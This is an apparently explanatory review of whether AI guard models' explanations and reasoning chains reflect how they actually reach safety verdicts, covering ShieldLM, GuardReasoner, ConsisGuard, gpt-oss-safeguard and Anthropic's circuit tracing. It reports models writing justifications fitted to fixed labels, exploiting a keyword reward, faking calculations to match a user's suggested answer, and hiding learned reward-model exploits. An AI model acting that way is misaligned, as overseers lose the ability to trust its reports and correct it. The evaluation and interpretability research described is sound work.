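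The guard models may have scored this low even when they pointed to the right place. If the reference passage has 10 words and a guard model quotes a 100-word paragraph containing all of them, its precision is 10% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of 18%. The reference models also had to quote evidence for "safe" labels, and it is hard to say which words make a text safe. Even a perfect score would show only that the guard model quotes the same words as the reference models, since Wu and colleagues did not check whether those words had caused its verdict.

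Guard models that screen images also make mistakes about the image in their explanations. They mention things that aren't there, or misjudge whether something that is there is dangerous. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* that these errors were widespread, and that larger or more accurate models did not consistently make fewer of them. A mistaken explanation can still reflect how the model reached its verdict, for example if the model mistook a phone for a gun and blocked the image for that reason.

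### Explanations written to fit a label

Guard models were trained on another model's justifications before YuFeng-XGuard. *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that gives a label and then an analysis. People labelled chatbots' replies as safe, unsafe or controversial. Having them write a paragraph about each reply would have been slow, so the team gave the labels to GPT-4 and had it write the analyses. They told GPT-4 to make sure its analysis and answer "match the answers we have already told you".

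GPT-4 would not always have chosen those labels itself. When it judged the replies in ShieldLM's test set, it agreed with the human labels 79.2% of the time. If the training set was similar, GPT-4 was justifying a label it would have rejected in roughly a fifth of the analyses. The Chinese prompt for controversial replies also specified the kind of controversy involved and instructed GPT-4 not to use phrases such as "according to the known controversy criteria". The guard model was therefore trained on analyses from which GPT-4 had been instructed to omit something it relied on.

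Zhang, Lu and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4's analyses by hand and found 94.5% reasonable and 98% consistent with the label. They applied similar criteria to 200 of ShieldLM's own analyses and concluded that these meaningfully interpret how ShieldLM reaches its decisions. But they tested whether the analyses were plausible, not whether they reflected how the model had actually decided.

Such training doesn't teach a model to report its own reasons. Two guard models might both label the dog post unsafe, one because of the request for poison and the other because of the account line. The training example doesn't depend on which model is learning from it, so both are given the same explanation, that the post asks how to poison an animal. Training rewards them equally for reproducing it, even though it is true only of the first model.

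Training on explanations can still influence what a model learns to rely on. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed the analyses from the training data, ShieldLM's accuracy fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percentage points across four test sets, even though it gives the label first either way. Learning to write about the dangerous part of a reply may lead the network to give that part more weight in the label. That would also make the explanations more faithful, but the study measured only the gain in accuracy.

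Some developers reward explanations for agreeing with the verdict. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write 30 to 100 words on why each query raised a concern that they had already assigned to it. They trained a guard model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to improve it. An early version of the reward checked only for keywords. They show an output that exploited this by calling a query harmless and then arguing that it was harmful because it asked for places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking age. They replaced the keyword reward with a judge model that also checks whether the label is correct and whether the explanation agrees with it.

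This makes the output more coherent, but it may also remove a useful warning. A reader who sees "harmless" followed by an argument for "harmful" knows something has gone wrong. If the model has learned to always make its explanation match its label, it is more likely to defend a wrong label convincingly.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that asking a model to justify a known label encourages it to reason in support of a decision already made. They add that developers of reasoning guard models generally don't test whether the reasoning is faithful. Their own model writes the cases for "safe" and "unsafe" before it decides.

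*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a way to filter out justifications that a model would write for either label. The developers asked a language model why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe. They kept its explanation only if it supported the correct label both times, even though one question assumed the wrong label. Operators could try something similar on a finished guard model by replacing its first token with the opposite verdict and asking for the explanation. If the model produces equally good explanations for both verdicts, they depend heavily on the label and provide little evidence of why the model chose it.

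Developers may compare a guard model's explanation with another model's reasoning, even when the guard model's own hidden reasoning is of central interest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that decides without writing any reasoning and reconstructs a written version on request. The developers scored the reconstruction by how closely it matched the reasoning of the guard model's teacher model. They also replaced the guard model's internal states and measured how its confidence changed. This tests whether the states affect the verdict, but not whether the reconstruction describes them.

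Training on explanations can improve faithfulness if the explanations come from the model's own behaviour. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) estimated how much each input word contributed to the model's prediction, built one-word explanations from the estimates, and trained the model on them. Measured faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks and in all three styles of explanation, with signs of improvement on new tasks and longer explanations. The method could also work for guard models, although the models in the study were not monitors. In the example of the two guard models, each would be trained on a different explanation if the estimates were accurate.

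### What explanations do to readers

Explanations can make people trust a system more even when nobody has tested whether the explanations are faithful. In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks for text altered to mislead a language model, repairs it and explains the repair. They compared a version prompted to analyse the text step by step with one given the same prompt without that instruction. Two people rated both versions' explanations for 40 repairs while looking at the original and repaired text. The first four ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

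| Rating | Without step-by-step analysis | With step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2.99 | 4.09 |
| Specificity | 3.02 | 3.92 |
| Usefulness against similar attacks | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| Conciseness | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Would trust the system enough to deploy it | 42.5% | 72.5% |

Both versions gave explanations, so the rise from 42.5% to 72.5% doesn't measure the effect of adding them. The figures are percentages of items, not of people. Guan and colleagues counted an item as trusted if at least one of the two raters said yes, which makes both figures higher than the average rater's rate unless the two always agreed. If the raters answered independently and were equally likely to say yes, each rater's rate would have risen from about 24% to about 48%, which is still a large increase.

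All 40 items were successful repairs, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help a reader notice a failure. Failures were common, with 10% to 49% of attacks still succeeding against the defence, depending on the type of attack and the set of texts. An explanation that raises trust equally in good and bad repairs would make the system more dangerous to use. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of failures also need to be evaluated.

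Some of the explanations are specific but wrong. In one case, the system corrects "gaol" to "goal", calls the two words homophones and suggests that the misspelling was meant to get past a keyword filter. "Gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way, so it is not a homophone of "goal". The attack was meant to make a model misjudge whether two questions had the same meaning, and no keyword filter was involved. The correction is still right, so a reader who checks only the corrected sentence would have little reason to doubt the explanation.

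### Longer justifications

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested whether asking for a longer explanation helps when a short one leaves out a cause. They studied 75 models, none acting as a monitor, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, checked whether the answer changed, and looked for the inserted word in the new explanation. Their prompts asked for several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive.

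In one case, Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It first answered that this was uncertain, since he might have been sweeping indoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered that he was outdoors, because he was sweeping the ground. The second explanation didn't mention "greyish", and it used the same fact about sweeping to support a different answer.

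Longer explanations mention more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of the words that made no difference. An explanation that repeats the whole input would get a perfect score on tests that look only for omissions, because it includes every influential word, but a reader would learn nothing from it about which words mattered.

Inserted words also rarely change the answer. On one task, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The table uses invented mention rates for 1,000 inserted words, 14 of which change the answer, to show how this rarity can affect a reader's conclusions.

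| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Other words mentioned | 99 of 986 | 493 of 986 |
| Share of mentioned words that were influential | 6.6% | 2.4% |

The long explanations name five more of the real causes than the short ones do, but also 394 more false ones. Siegel and colleagues show that a common measure of faithfulness, the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it, gives short explanations higher scores in this situation. In the example, the correlation is 0.15 for the short explanations and 0.08 for the long ones.

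They therefore propose a measure that combines a model's results across several lengths. The score is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information about which words mattered and 1 if they identify those words perfectly. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. But Siegel and colleagues point out that on ordinary common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones people would accept. If a guard model relies on a forbidden cue, however, its most acceptable explanation would leave the cue out.

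Guard models are designed to give explanations of different lengths. YuFeng-XGuard is prompted for a concise justification and ShieldLM for a detailed one, while Huang and colleagues trained their model on explanations of at most 100 words. None of the three teams reports testing whether longer explanations reveal more of what actually caused the verdict.

A long explanation is most useful as a list of things to test. If the guard model returns a probability, an operator can delete each item from the input and see how far the probability falls. The list may still omit the real cause, especially if the explanations in the training data never mentioned anything like it. The forum's moderator should therefore test the account line whether or not the explanation mentions it.

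## Guard models that reason before the verdict: does the reasoning decide anything?

A guard model that writes its reasoning before its verdict can base the verdict on that reasoning, unlike one that explains only on request. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models that reason first. Other researchers have since used its public training data to test whether the reasoning matters.

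### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

GuardReasoner reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply. It writes a few steps of reasoning and then gives three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the reply is harmful. Training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes the reasoning for about 127,000 examples. It receives each prompt and reply along with the correct labels, and its instructions tell it to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion.
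2. A Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters learns to reproduce the reasoning followed by the labels.
3. The model then answers the training examples several times each. Where it gets an example right on some attempts and wrong on others, further training teaches it to prefer a correct output, including its reasoning, to an incorrect one. Examples that it usually gets wrong carry more weight.

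If x is the input, r the reasoning and y the labels, the second stage maximises

log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r).

This doesn't require the reasoning to affect the verdict. A model that picks y from x alone and then writes a suitable r can score just as well. The third stage sorts outputs by whether their labels are correct, so it doesn't favour reasoning that contributed to the label over reasoning that only came before it. Like ShieldLM, the guard model learns from justifications of known labels, even though it writes its reasoning before its verdict.

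Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how well the reasoning matches the verdict. To test the explanations, they took cases where the model disagreed with the benchmark's label, showed three people the model's prediction and explanation, and asked them for a new label. With the new labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 score rose from 84.1% to 91.0%. Some of the original labels were surely wrong. But the reviewers saw only cases where the model had been marked wrong, along with its explanation, so its score could hardly have fallen. A second group that saw the same texts without the explanations would have shown how much the explanations influenced the reviewers.

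### The same model trained without reasoning

Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning with a large gain in accuracy. Their 1-billion-parameter model averaged 74.7% when they trained it on labels alone and 81.0% after the second stage. The three scores behind the first figure average 72.3%, which would make the gain larger. But about two-thirds of that larger gain comes from detecting refusals, where the label-only model scored 68.1%. Another label-only model, trained on one of the four datasets instead of all four, scored 88.0% on refusals, higher than the reasoning model's 86.0%. The first label-only model's low refusal score therefore probably came from how they mixed the datasets, not from the lack of reasoning.

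*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, June 2026) reports a stricter comparison. Na trained two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's examples, with the same settings and one pass through the data. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Over three training runs each, the average F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

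On an older and smaller model, T5-base, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02% to 72.97%. Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have trouble continuing from long text it wrote itself. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that generates no text. It scored 82.90%, compared with 82.05% for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and needed about a hundredth of the computation.

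Learning to reason did not make a small guard model more accurate on these benchmarks. This doesn't show what the reasoning does in a model that has learned to write it, because two models can reach the same score in different ways and make different mistakes. To test whether a reasoning model depends on its chain of thought, one has to make that same model skip it.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on GuardReasoner's data. Its accuracy on nine sets of safety tests was 80.6% with reasoning and about 77% when it had to answer at once. The reasoning must therefore have changed the label on at least 3 or 4 texts in every 100. Some of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar format, since the model had learned to reason before answering. Before this training, the Llama model was slightly more accurate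 without reasoning (80.0% against 77.7%).

Chegini and colleagues also counted how verdicts changed. Without reasoning, a Llama model of the same size wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others. They present this as an example of reasoning improving accuracy. But the model's error rates suggest that the counts come from before it was trained. If so, its overall accuracy fell with reasoning, which means that reasoning must also have made it miss nearly 1,000 more unsafe texts. The reasoning changed many verdicts, mostly to "safe".

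### Whether a stable verdict is a fixed verdict

Na concludes that a guard model's reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. In Na's account, the model has an implicit first verdict y₀, the label it would give from the input alone. It writes reasoning to fit y₀ and then gives its final verdict y, which nearly always equals y₀.

Na's main evidence is that the verdict rarely changes when the model writes new reasoning for the same text. Na sampled several chains of thought for each input and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also points out that the reasoning can't contain information about the correct label that isn't already in the input, because the model generates it from the input. Na grants that this argument is limited, since reasoning could still make the label easier to work out.

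The resampling test compares chains with each other, not with y₀, so agreement between chains doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary. If someone works out 17 × 24 by long multiplication ten times and gets 408 each time, the working was still useful, even though it added no information to the question. A guard model that reasoned carefully and effectively would also reach the same verdict every time.

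A majority vote also hides some of the variation. If seven of ten chains end in "harmful" and three in "harmless", the majority verdict is "harmful", and repeating the vote will usually give the same result. For the smallest model, GuardReasoner's third training stage used about 23,000 examples whose sampled outputs included both right and wrong answers. That is 18% of the training set, although four versions of the model contributed to the total.

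Even if the reasoning did change only 5% of verdicts, it could still correct many mistakes. Suppose 15 of 100 first verdicts are wrong and the reasoning changes five. If all five changes were corrections, they would remove a third of the errors. Na's formula implies that at least 95% of the first errors must survive, but it wrongly applies the rate of change across all texts to the mistakes alone.

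The other evidence comes from a probe that Na trained on the model's internal state at a late token in the reasoning chain, then applied to an early and a middle token. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early and the late token. Na takes this to mean that the model settles on its verdict before it writes the chain.

The probe's reading would stay flat if the verdict were fixed, but also if the probe had learned nothing and returned 0.67 for every text. Na doesn't report the probe's accuracy. A reading of 0.67 is also surprisingly low at the moment of the verdict, when the model's own confidence is usually close to 0 or 1. If 0.67 is an average over many texts, it could hide a rise on some and a fall on others. The early token is already part of the chain, so the reading there doesn't show what the model would have decided before writing anything.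 A more useful measure would be how often the early reading predicts the final verdict on texts where different chains lead to different verdicts.

Chegini and colleagues measured the same thing more directly and got a different result. They stopped the chain after each token, made the model give its label, and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, the Llama model's probability was 9% at the start and 99% at the end. The reasoning clearly did more than justify a first verdict here, since it moved the model from the right label to the wrong one.

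The average probability of "unsafe" across all false alarms also rose steadily during the reasoning, including in the model trained on GuardReasoner's data. This average is less informative than the single case because Chegini and colleagues selected texts that the model ended up calling unsafe, so the probability had to be high at the end. The rise therefore doesn't show that reasoning generally pushes verdicts towards "unsafe", and the 705 cleared texts suggest the opposite for at least one model.

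The two studies can both be right, because they used models of different sizes and looked at different texts. Many requests in safety benchmarks are so plainly harmful or harmless that no reasoning is needed, so most verdicts may be settled early. Reasoning could still matter for the disputed texts.

### Edits that would separate the two explanations

Repeated chains of reasoning should agree whether the verdict was fixed in advance or the reasoning reliably determines it. The two cases should give different results when someone alters the chain, as Lanham and colleagues did with answers to exam questions. The last edit in the table is a control.

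| Edit to the guard model's chain | If the verdict was already fixed | If the chain decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it and ask for the label at once | Same label | Different label on texts that need working out |
| Reverse one important step and let the model continue | Same label | Label often changes |
| Substitute an argument for the opposite label, without its conclusion | Same label | Label usually changes |
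| Reword it without changing its meaning | Same label | Same label |

For the post about poisoning a dog, a tester could change "the author wants to kill the dog" in the model's reasoning to "the author wants to protect the dog from poison". If the model continues from the altered step and still returns "unsafe", that step didn't determine the label. The original step may still have mattered in the original run, because the post is still in the model's input and the model may have used it to correct the change. A remark such as "but the post asks for the quickest poison" would be a sign of such a correction.

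The tester should also remove any sentence that states the label. If the chain contains "so this request is harmful", the model can copy "harmful" into its verdict whether or not the earlier steps had any effect. The tester should count borderline texts separately, because averaging them with hundreds of obvious cases will make the verdict look fixed.

Na's study includes none of these edits. The first would test Na's account most directly, because it reveals y₀. Chegini and colleagues come close to this test by comparing the same model with and without its chain.

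### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that a guard model's reasoning and verdict sometimes disagree. It calls the mismatch under-enforcement when the reasoning identifies a harm but the label is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the label is "unsafe". This suggests that guard models don't always write their reasoning only to support the verdict, since the two would then always agree.

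They define two properties that a guard model's reasoning should have. Policy grounding means the reasoning correctly applies the written safety policy to the text. Decision entailment means the label follows from the reasoning. Invented outputs for the pet owners' forum, whose policy bans requests for ways to hurt animals, show how reasoning can have one property without the other.

| Reasoning about the dog post | Label | Policy grounding | Decision entailment |
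|---|---|---|---|
| It asks for a way to poison a dog, which the policy bans | Unsafe | Good | Good |
| It asks for a way to poison a dog, which the policy bans | Safe | Good | Bad |
| It complains about noise, which the policy bans | Unsafe | Bad | Good |

A judge model scores each of the two properties from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues call the weighted average of these scores policy execution consistency.

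They train their own guard model, ConsisGuard, in two stages. First, DeepSeek-R1 writes reasoning for examples with known labels, and they train only on the examples with high consistency scores. Then they look for the attention heads (small components inside the network) that most affect the reasoning and those that most affect the label. They sum each group's average activations and train the model to keep the two sums, and the difference between them, close to the values seen in consistent examples.

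The table shows what happened when they left out each stage of the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Prompts: F1 | Prompts: consistency | Replies: F1 | Replies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 69.94% | 8.02 | 68.05% | 8.42 |
| Without the selected examples | 75.90% | 9.13 | 77.85% | 9.30 |
| Without the internal alignment | 81.10% | 9.11 | 80.78% | 9.09 |
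| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58% | 9.39 | 81.65% | 9.41 |

The examples account for most of the gain in accuracy. The internal alignment adds less than one percentage point to the F1 scores and about 0.3 to consistency. In a second table, the same untrained model has the same F1 scores but consistency scores of 8.39 and 8.50. The 8.39 is 0.37 higher than the earlier score for the same model, a bigger difference than the alignment made. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say whether the alignment affected consistency at all.

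Higher consistency doesn't always bring higher accuracy either. Wang and colleagues replaced ConsisGuard's internal alignment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, much like GuardReasoner's third stage. This version scored 9.65 and 9.71 for consistency, compared with ConsisGuard's 9.36 and 9.42, but its F1 scores were 0.9 percentage points lower on prompts and 0.8 lower on replies. Removing policy grounding from the criteria for selecting training examples lowered F1 by about 1.6 points, and removing decision entailment lowered it by about 0.7.

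The judge model that assigns these consistency scores may make mistakes. Its published instructions for decision entailment require it to compare the reasoning with the label, deduct two points for each type of harm the reasoning misses, and check for cases where the guard model "mistakenly" marks something as unharmful. For the last two steps, the judge has to form its own opinion of the text, so the score partly measures whether the guard model was right. That could explain some of the link that Wang and colleagues find between low consistency and low F1. They also use the same kinds of score to select training examples and to evaluate the result, which favours models that write reasoning the judge scores highly. They warn that the scores may carry the evaluator's bias and say they don't treat them as ground truth.

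### Do the two findings conflict?

Na describes reasoning that the model writes to fit the verdict, while Wang and colleagues describe reasoning that contradicts it. These contradictions are a problem for the simplest version of Na's account, in which the model already has a verdict and writes reasoning to support it. They are equally a problem for the idea that the reasoning always determines the verdict, since a model that followed its reasoning would not return the opposite label.

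Both sets of results would make sense if the model based its reasoning and its label largely on the text it was judging, with neither fully determining the other. The two agree most of the time because the text is usually clear, but they can disagree on difficult texts. One could check this by having the model label the texts where it contradicted itself again, this time without reasoning first. If the new labels usually matched the original ones, the original labels probably came from the text rather than the reasoning.

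The contradictions are also probably uncommon. The judge's instructions cap the score for a direct contradiction at 3 out of 10. If decision entailment alone averaged 9.39, at most about 9% of outputs could be direct contradictions, even if every other output scored 10. Na's resampling test would not have detected contradictions, because it recorded only the verdicts. A model that argued for "harmless" and then returned "harmful" every time would have counted as stable.

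Wang and colleagues' scores have the opposite weakness. A chain that the model wrote only to defend a fixed verdict would get full marks for decision entailment, and for policy grounding too if it cited the right rule. In the forum example, if the account line caused the verdict but the reasoning mentioned only the poison, the judge would give the output 10 out of 10. ConsisGuard's scores therefore measure whether the record is coherent, which an operator needs, but not whether it is faithful.

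As with Huang and colleagues' guard model, training away contradictions may remove a useful warning. That loss would be acceptable if the label now depended on the reasoning. The internal alignment is meant to create this dependence, but matching average activations is indirect evidence of it at best. Wang and colleagues could have tested for it by editing the reasoning and checking whether ConsisGuard's labels changed more often than those of the version without alignment.

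### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

Reasoning has another effect on guard models that matters to operators. A busy service must avoid blocking many harmless messages, so its operators may accept false alarms on only 1% of safe texts. They raise the blocking threshold until false alarms fall to that limit, then measure the model's recall, the share of unsafe texts it still catches.

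Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of unsafe texts at this setting, while the reasoning guard model caught only 10.1%. The two are different kinds of network, so the gap isn't due to reasoning alone. Chegini and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better by running their 8-billion-parameter guard model with and without it. The model caught 40.0% when it answered immediately and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning made it more accurate overall.

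The loss arises because reasoning pushes the model's scores to extremes, even when its verdict is wrong. At the ordinary threshold, the reasoning model flags about 769 of every 1,000 unsafe texts and 153 of every 1,000 safe ones. Nearly all the flagged texts have scores close to 1, so cutting the false alarms from 153 to 10 requires a threshold so high that only 138 of the unsafe texts are still flagged. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts tend to have middling scores, so a moderate threshold removes them.

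Training on GuardReasoner's data seems to have caused much of this. Before the training, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without. The training lowered the rate with reasoning by 15.7 points and raised the rate without it by 8.2. Every reasoning chain in the training data leads to the label it argues for, so the model may have learned to treat the label as certain once it has written an argument. If so, the final label depends on the written reasoning, at least in that the reasoning removes any remaining doubt. It is still unclear whether the model could easily have written a different argument.

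Reasoning can also raise recall at this limit. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions where the task was to spot answers the source text didn't support, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of those answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms there to begin with. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%.

The near-certainty also makes explanations harder to test. If the probability of "unsafe" after the reasoning is 0.999 both with and without the account line, the forum's moderator learns very little from deleting the line. She would learn more if she read the probability before the model starts reasoning, or sampled many chains with and without the line and compared how often they end in "unsafe".

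Asking the model to state its confidence is no substitute for using its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its label. With reasoning, these scores caught an average of 15.5% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit, and none on four of the nine test sets. The model's token probabilities caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without it.

### What OpenAI says about gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning

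In October 2025, OpenAI released two open guard models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The models read a developer's policy, reason about how it applies to a text and then return a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online safety group ROOST, also presents the reasoning as a way to audit decisions.

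OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), is more cautious, warning that the models' chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. It attributes this to OpenAI's deliberate choice not to optimise the chain of thought directly, so training did not reward or penalise what the models wrote there.

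Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, GuardReasoner and ConsisGuard trained the reasoning itself to look right. Their chains are probably tidier, but a model that learns to write acceptable reasons may also learn to leave out unacceptable ones. A chain that wasn't trained this way is more likely to include an awkward remark about an account's history, if the model needs to write one at all, so gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning is a better place to look for clues about how the model reached its verdict. None of the three documents reports a test of whether the reasoning determines the label.

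OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments. OpenAI writes that this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. But the reward depended on the judgment, so a model that reached the same judgments would have received the same reward even if its reasoning had no effect on them.

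The user guide also recommends a second explanation, a sentence or two in which the model justifies its decision after making it. The guide's sample output gives the label first, then "confidence" and a "rationale". By then the model has already written its chain of thought in a separate channel, so the developer gets two accounts of the same verdict. The short one is post hoc and may omit things that the chain mentions. In Young's hint experiments, the model from which OpenAI built the larger guard model mentioned the hint in most of its chains but never in its final answers. A forum that stores only the rationale could therefore be discarding the more informative account.

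Wu and colleagues tested the smaller version in their comparison of guard models. Its verdicts scored between 80% and 87%, and it was the best at naming the category of risk among the six models they tested. The evidence in its explanations overlapped with the reference passages by only 10% to 13%, about the same as for YuFeng-XGuard, and the same caveats apply.

OpenAI agrees with Na that reasoning isn't always worthwhile. Its technical report states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model should examine. The supposed advantage of reasoning is that the model can apply a policy it has never seen. OpenAI's internal test counted an answer as correct only if the model applied several policies to a text without error. The larger guard model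 scored 46.3%, and the model it was built from scored 32.5%. Both models reason, so the gain came from the extra training.

Na expects reasoning to help with this kind of task, where rules have several parts or refer to each other. If the forum's policy bans advice on harming animals except in posts by verified vets about euthanasia, the model has to check the exception before it can decide, and it may need to write that check down. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is open, a developer could test whether the label depends on the written check by changing "the author is a verified vet" to "the author is not a verified vet" in the reasoning and letting the model continue to its label.

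## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal computation

Editing a monitor's input or reasoning can show what affects the verdict, but not how the network computes the verdict from them. Interpretability researchers study that by examining the model's activations. If they can work out how a model reached an answer, they can compare this with the model's own explanation. Researchers at Anthropic did this with a chat model doing simple arithmetic.

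### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two pathways that run in parallel:

- A rough pathway estimates the size of the sum. It treats the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at "near 92".
- A precise pathway works out only the last digit. It has a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

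Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The team then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but the pathways the team found don't include a carrying step. The team also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same pathways, so the way they asked the question had not made the model switch methods.

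The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final digit, 5. It is wrong about how the model got the other digit, which came from the rough estimate. The method it describes is still valid, so a reader can use it to check the sum, much as the forum's moderator can reread a post to check a guard model's argument.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately as training improved its answers. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another model that doesn't add the way schools teach. That model represents each number as positions on several circles and adds the positions on each circle separately. On a circle with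 ten positions, for example, 36 would be at 6, 59 at 9 and their sum at 5.

### How far to trust the trace

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so looking at individual neurons explains little. The Anthropic team instead trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affected each other and the answer. They then removed the minor features and grouped similar ones by hand.

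The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the team changed features in the original and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tested the addition rule on a journal citation, where the model used it to predict the year 1995. Swapping the "6 plus 9" features for "9 plus 9" ones changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

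These tests are good evidence that the features matter, but the method misses a lot. It gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. It also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. The trace could have missed a carrying step, so not finding one is weaker evidence against the model's explanation than finding the rough pathway, which the explanation leaves out.

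When researchers group features by hand, they may also see what they hope to find. *ADAG* (2026) points out that findings of a two-step path for state capitals, in Claude Haiku and in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, depended on people interpreting the graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features instead, and it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. But researchers already knew what that step should be, and they usually wouldn't know this for a guard model's verdict on an unusual post.

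### An explanation that matches, and one worked out backwards

Some post-hoc explanations do fit the computation traced inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the team suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a competing diagnosis. So the explanation included a step that had affected the answer, although many other features were active too.

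The difference may arise because doctors name the suspected diagnosis when they explain why they asked a question, while people rarely describe adding numbers by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. If so, a monitor's explanation would be least reliable when the real reason for its verdict is one that people rarely give, such as a forbidden cue.

The team also traced reasoning that the model wrote before its final answer. In one problem, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. The trace shows that the model divided 4 by 5, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the team changed the user's answer, the model changed its written working to reach the new one. On a problem the model could solve, finding the square root of 0.64, its working stayed correct whatever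 answer the user suggested.

The hint studies showed that a suggested answer can change a model's reasoning. In this case, the trace shows that the model worked backwards from the suggested answer. A guard model could do the same with a hint about the verdict, but the team did not test one. They also had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose the problem, and they could not show why the model used the hint at all.

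A trace can also reveal a cause that a model has learned not to mention. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models used in its training, and penalised it for talking about the flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 test conversations. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

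### A word put in the model's mouth

People can also ask a model to explain an output it did not produce. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several Claude models to read a sentence and name the word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey wrote the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

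Lindsey then repeated the test while changing the model's activations:

1. Record the activations when someone asks the model to talk about bread, and subtract the average for 100 other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
2. Add this difference to the activations while the model reads the sentence, before the filled-in reply.
3. Ask again whether the model meant to say "bread".

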